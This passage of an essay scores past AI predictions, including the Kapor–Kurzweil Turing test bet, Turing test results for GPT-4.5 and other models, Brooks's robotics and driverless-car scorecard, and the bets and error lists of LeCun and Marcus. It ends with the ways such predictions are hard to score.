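Kapor's side of the bet reads, "By 2029 no computer – or machine intelligence – will have passed the Turing test." *How hard should the Turing test be?*, a 2014 article, puts the stake at $20,000. The winner gives the money to charity. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

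1. Three judges each exchange typed messages with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate.
2. Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
3. The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

This is much harder than the test in Turing's 1950 forecast. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his figures of five minutes and 70 percent were a prediction about machines around 2000, not his criterion for passing. People have often confused the two. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled a third of the judges. Kurzweil was unimpressed and did not claim to have won his bet.

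The experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, mentioned earlier, in which judges had to choose between a person and a machine, come closer to the bet. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results:

| System | Length of chat | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young internet user | 5 minutes | 73% |
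| GPT-4.5, told only that it was in a Turing test | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same character | 15 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-5, with the same character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

GPT-4.5 met the standard in Turing's forecast even without a character to play, since judges were right only 64 percent of the time. But they were right about ELIZA, a very crude program, only 77 percent of the time, which is within seven points of that standard. McCarthy had warned in 2007 that some people easily mistake a rather dumb program for an intelligent one.

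The models also did well partly by seeming less capable, because judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that the models needed people to tell them what would seem human.

Kapor could still win, because his bet allows two hours per candidate and lets a committee choose expert judges. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus objected that fooling ordinary people doesn't prove a machine could fool a trained judge. The extra time may help Kapor less than the experts would, since tripling the length of the chat made no difference to LLaMa's score. Unfamiliar languages may not help much either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would identify a language model. The judges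 were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of the predicted advantage.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether Kurzweil would win his bet. By late 2025, they gave him an 85 percent chance.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published three tables of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

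Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the thing happens sooner, so it is right even if the thing never happens. His record is therefore good evidence of whether he underestimated the speed of progress, and in robotics he did not. He predicted that no robot before 2028 would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had yet to see a reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks. He also predicted that no robot before 2028 would routinely carry parcels from a van into a house, and he knew of no plausible demonstration of that.

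His predictions with a deadline are riskier, because slow progress can prove them wrong. He expected that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that remember long-term context and don't fall into repetitive patterns. He now considers this too optimistic, because language models converse fluently but, in his view, still lack a proper memory of past events.

### LeCun's table and Marcus's lists

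In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023, users were reporting that ChatGPT and GPT-4 correctly predicted that the object would move. Perhaps nobody had written that exact sentence, but people have written a great deal about trays, carts and things that slide off shelves, and a model can apparently combine such descriptions. The failure of this example doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that text alone is not enough for physical work. The robot experiments described earlier are a better test of that view.

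Marcus published lists of mistakes made by language models. In January 2020 he reported that when two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. That August he and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on a story about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. These lists are not in the table because they recorded what existing systems got wrong, but people often read them as evidence of what the method could never do. In June 2022 the writer Scott Alexander reported that newer versions of GPT-3 got most of the questions right. Marcus replied that the same kinds of error kept appearing in new examples.

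He had meanwhile committed himself to tests that could prove him wrong. After Musk said in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not do three of these five things in that year:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions reliably about the plot and characters of a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
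- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not accept. In December 2024, Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their ten tasks include the earlier ones involving the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. They also include writing short biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The last three tasks are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.

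Brundage needs a system to do eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require work of prize-winning quality, which very few people could produce, and he cannot win unless the system does at least one of those three. The list no longer includes working as a cook, so he could win with a system that cannot make a cup of coffee. Neither result would settle whether AI had reached human level, though a win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AI can do office work.

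In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. How impressive this is depends on how many people disagreed with the predictions. If most informed people would have given each one a 95 percent chance, they would also have expected about sixteen to come true. Marcus says that few people would now publicly dispute his first prediction for 2026, that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

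### Driverless cars, radiologists and coding agents

Brooks has kept a list of twenty forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and by his count none had come true by the end of 2025. Tesla continued to miss its targets. In October 2025, according to Brooks, Musk said the company's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year. By November the target was to double the fleet, which had started at 30. Each car carried an employee who could step in.

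A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed one reason such services are hard to run. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but a car sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. This works if only a few cars need help at once, but the average rate of requests is a poor guide to the number on a day when every car needs help for the same reason. During the power cut, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dead lights, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

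Hinton's forecast about radiologists had a similar weakness, because reading images is only part of their job. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Amodei's forecast about code was much closer. By May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic's own share, given earlier, was not far below 90 percent. But Anthropic builds one of the leading coding agents and probably uses it far more than most companies, so the share for all software was presumably lower.

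### Three faults in scoring predictions

The training data of any model trained since January 2022 may include LeCun's question and the many discussions of it, so a correct answer now proves very little. A correct answer in 2023 was stronger evidence, because most of GPT-4's training text dated from before September 2021. A tester can get round this problem by changing the question, for example by asking what happens if someone jerks the table sideways very fast. The object may then slide or be left behind, and a model that had only memorised the usual answer would get this wrong.

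A single failure is also weak evidence of how often a system fails. If a system answers 95 percent of questions correctly, a critic who asks it 100 questions will almost certainly find a mistake. Marcus and Davis printed only a handful of GPT-3's mistakes in their article, but they published all 157 trials separately. GPT-3 clearly failed a little under half of them, and that rate is far more informative than the single example of the juice drinker who dies.

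The Kapor–Kurzweil bet has the same problem, because each trial has only three judges. If each judge independently labels the computer human with probability *q*, the chance that at least two do so is

3*q*² − 2*q*³

If judges could not tell a machine from a person, its *q* might be 0.5, and it would still fail this part of the test half the time. A machine with a *q* of 0.3 would pass about 22 percent of the time. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't say how to combine them. If one success in three were enough, the machine with a *q* of 0.3 would pass this part in about half of all sessions. It would be better for the committee to decide how to combine the trials before anyone sees a result.

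The third fault is that people can reword a claim after it fails. In January 2020, Brooks said that if something happened earlier than he had predicted, he would mark the prediction as too pessimistic. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. By the end of 2024 he was using one in San Francisco. He then introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he predicted but differ from what companies had promised. His reasons were that Waymo's cars sometimes need remote help and don't always stop exactly where he wants.

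The remote help is real and affects the cost of the service. But in mid-2026 he decided that services like Waymo's would count towards his other prediction, about 50 cities. That makes the prediction easier to refute, though he will almost certainly still be right, since Waymo was planning to reach only ten cities in 2026. If Waymo counts as driverless for the 50-city prediction, it should also count for the 2032 one, which would mean that prediction has failed.

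Brooks also counts language models as a success for his prediction that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He was right that something important would appear and that its key paper already existed. But he was wrong to expect it to replace deep learning, because language models are a form of deep learning, as his own description of how they work makes clear.

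Optimists do this too. In October 2025, Amodei defended his forecast by saying that AI was already writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. His original forecast had not been limited to those companies.

### Which claims failed most often

Among the settled predictions in the table, the optimists were wrong in six of seven cases, counting the executives as one case, each time because they expected success too early. Lenat's forecasts for Cyc followed the same pattern. The sceptics were wrong in four of six cases, counting one of Brooks's taxi predictions as a miss and the other as a hit. They did best when they predicted slow progress or slow adoption, as Levy did with chess and Brooks with the spread of driverless taxis. They did worst when they said a particular on-screen task needed something machines lacked.

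In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that at most one of a list of milestones would be reached by the end of 2025. The list included benchmark scores and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. One of them later wrote on the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very probably lose because of the benchmarks. He said his timelines had been "simply too long".

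These counts do not show how often sceptics or optimists are wrong in general, because the predictions were included for being famous. A bold claim that fails badly is more likely to become famous than a cautious one that comes true. In a 2002 article on the foundation that runs the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, however, Wired noted that people tend to remember the few predictions that came true, especially when the people who made them want the credit.

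The list is also biased against anyone who says "never". A single success refuted LeCun's claim about the table, but no number of failures could have proved it, because a better model might always come later. Such claims can therefore appear among the settled predictions only as mistakes. The record is good evidence against the particular examples sceptics chose, but much weaker evidence against the incapacity claim itself, which none of these tests was designed to settle.
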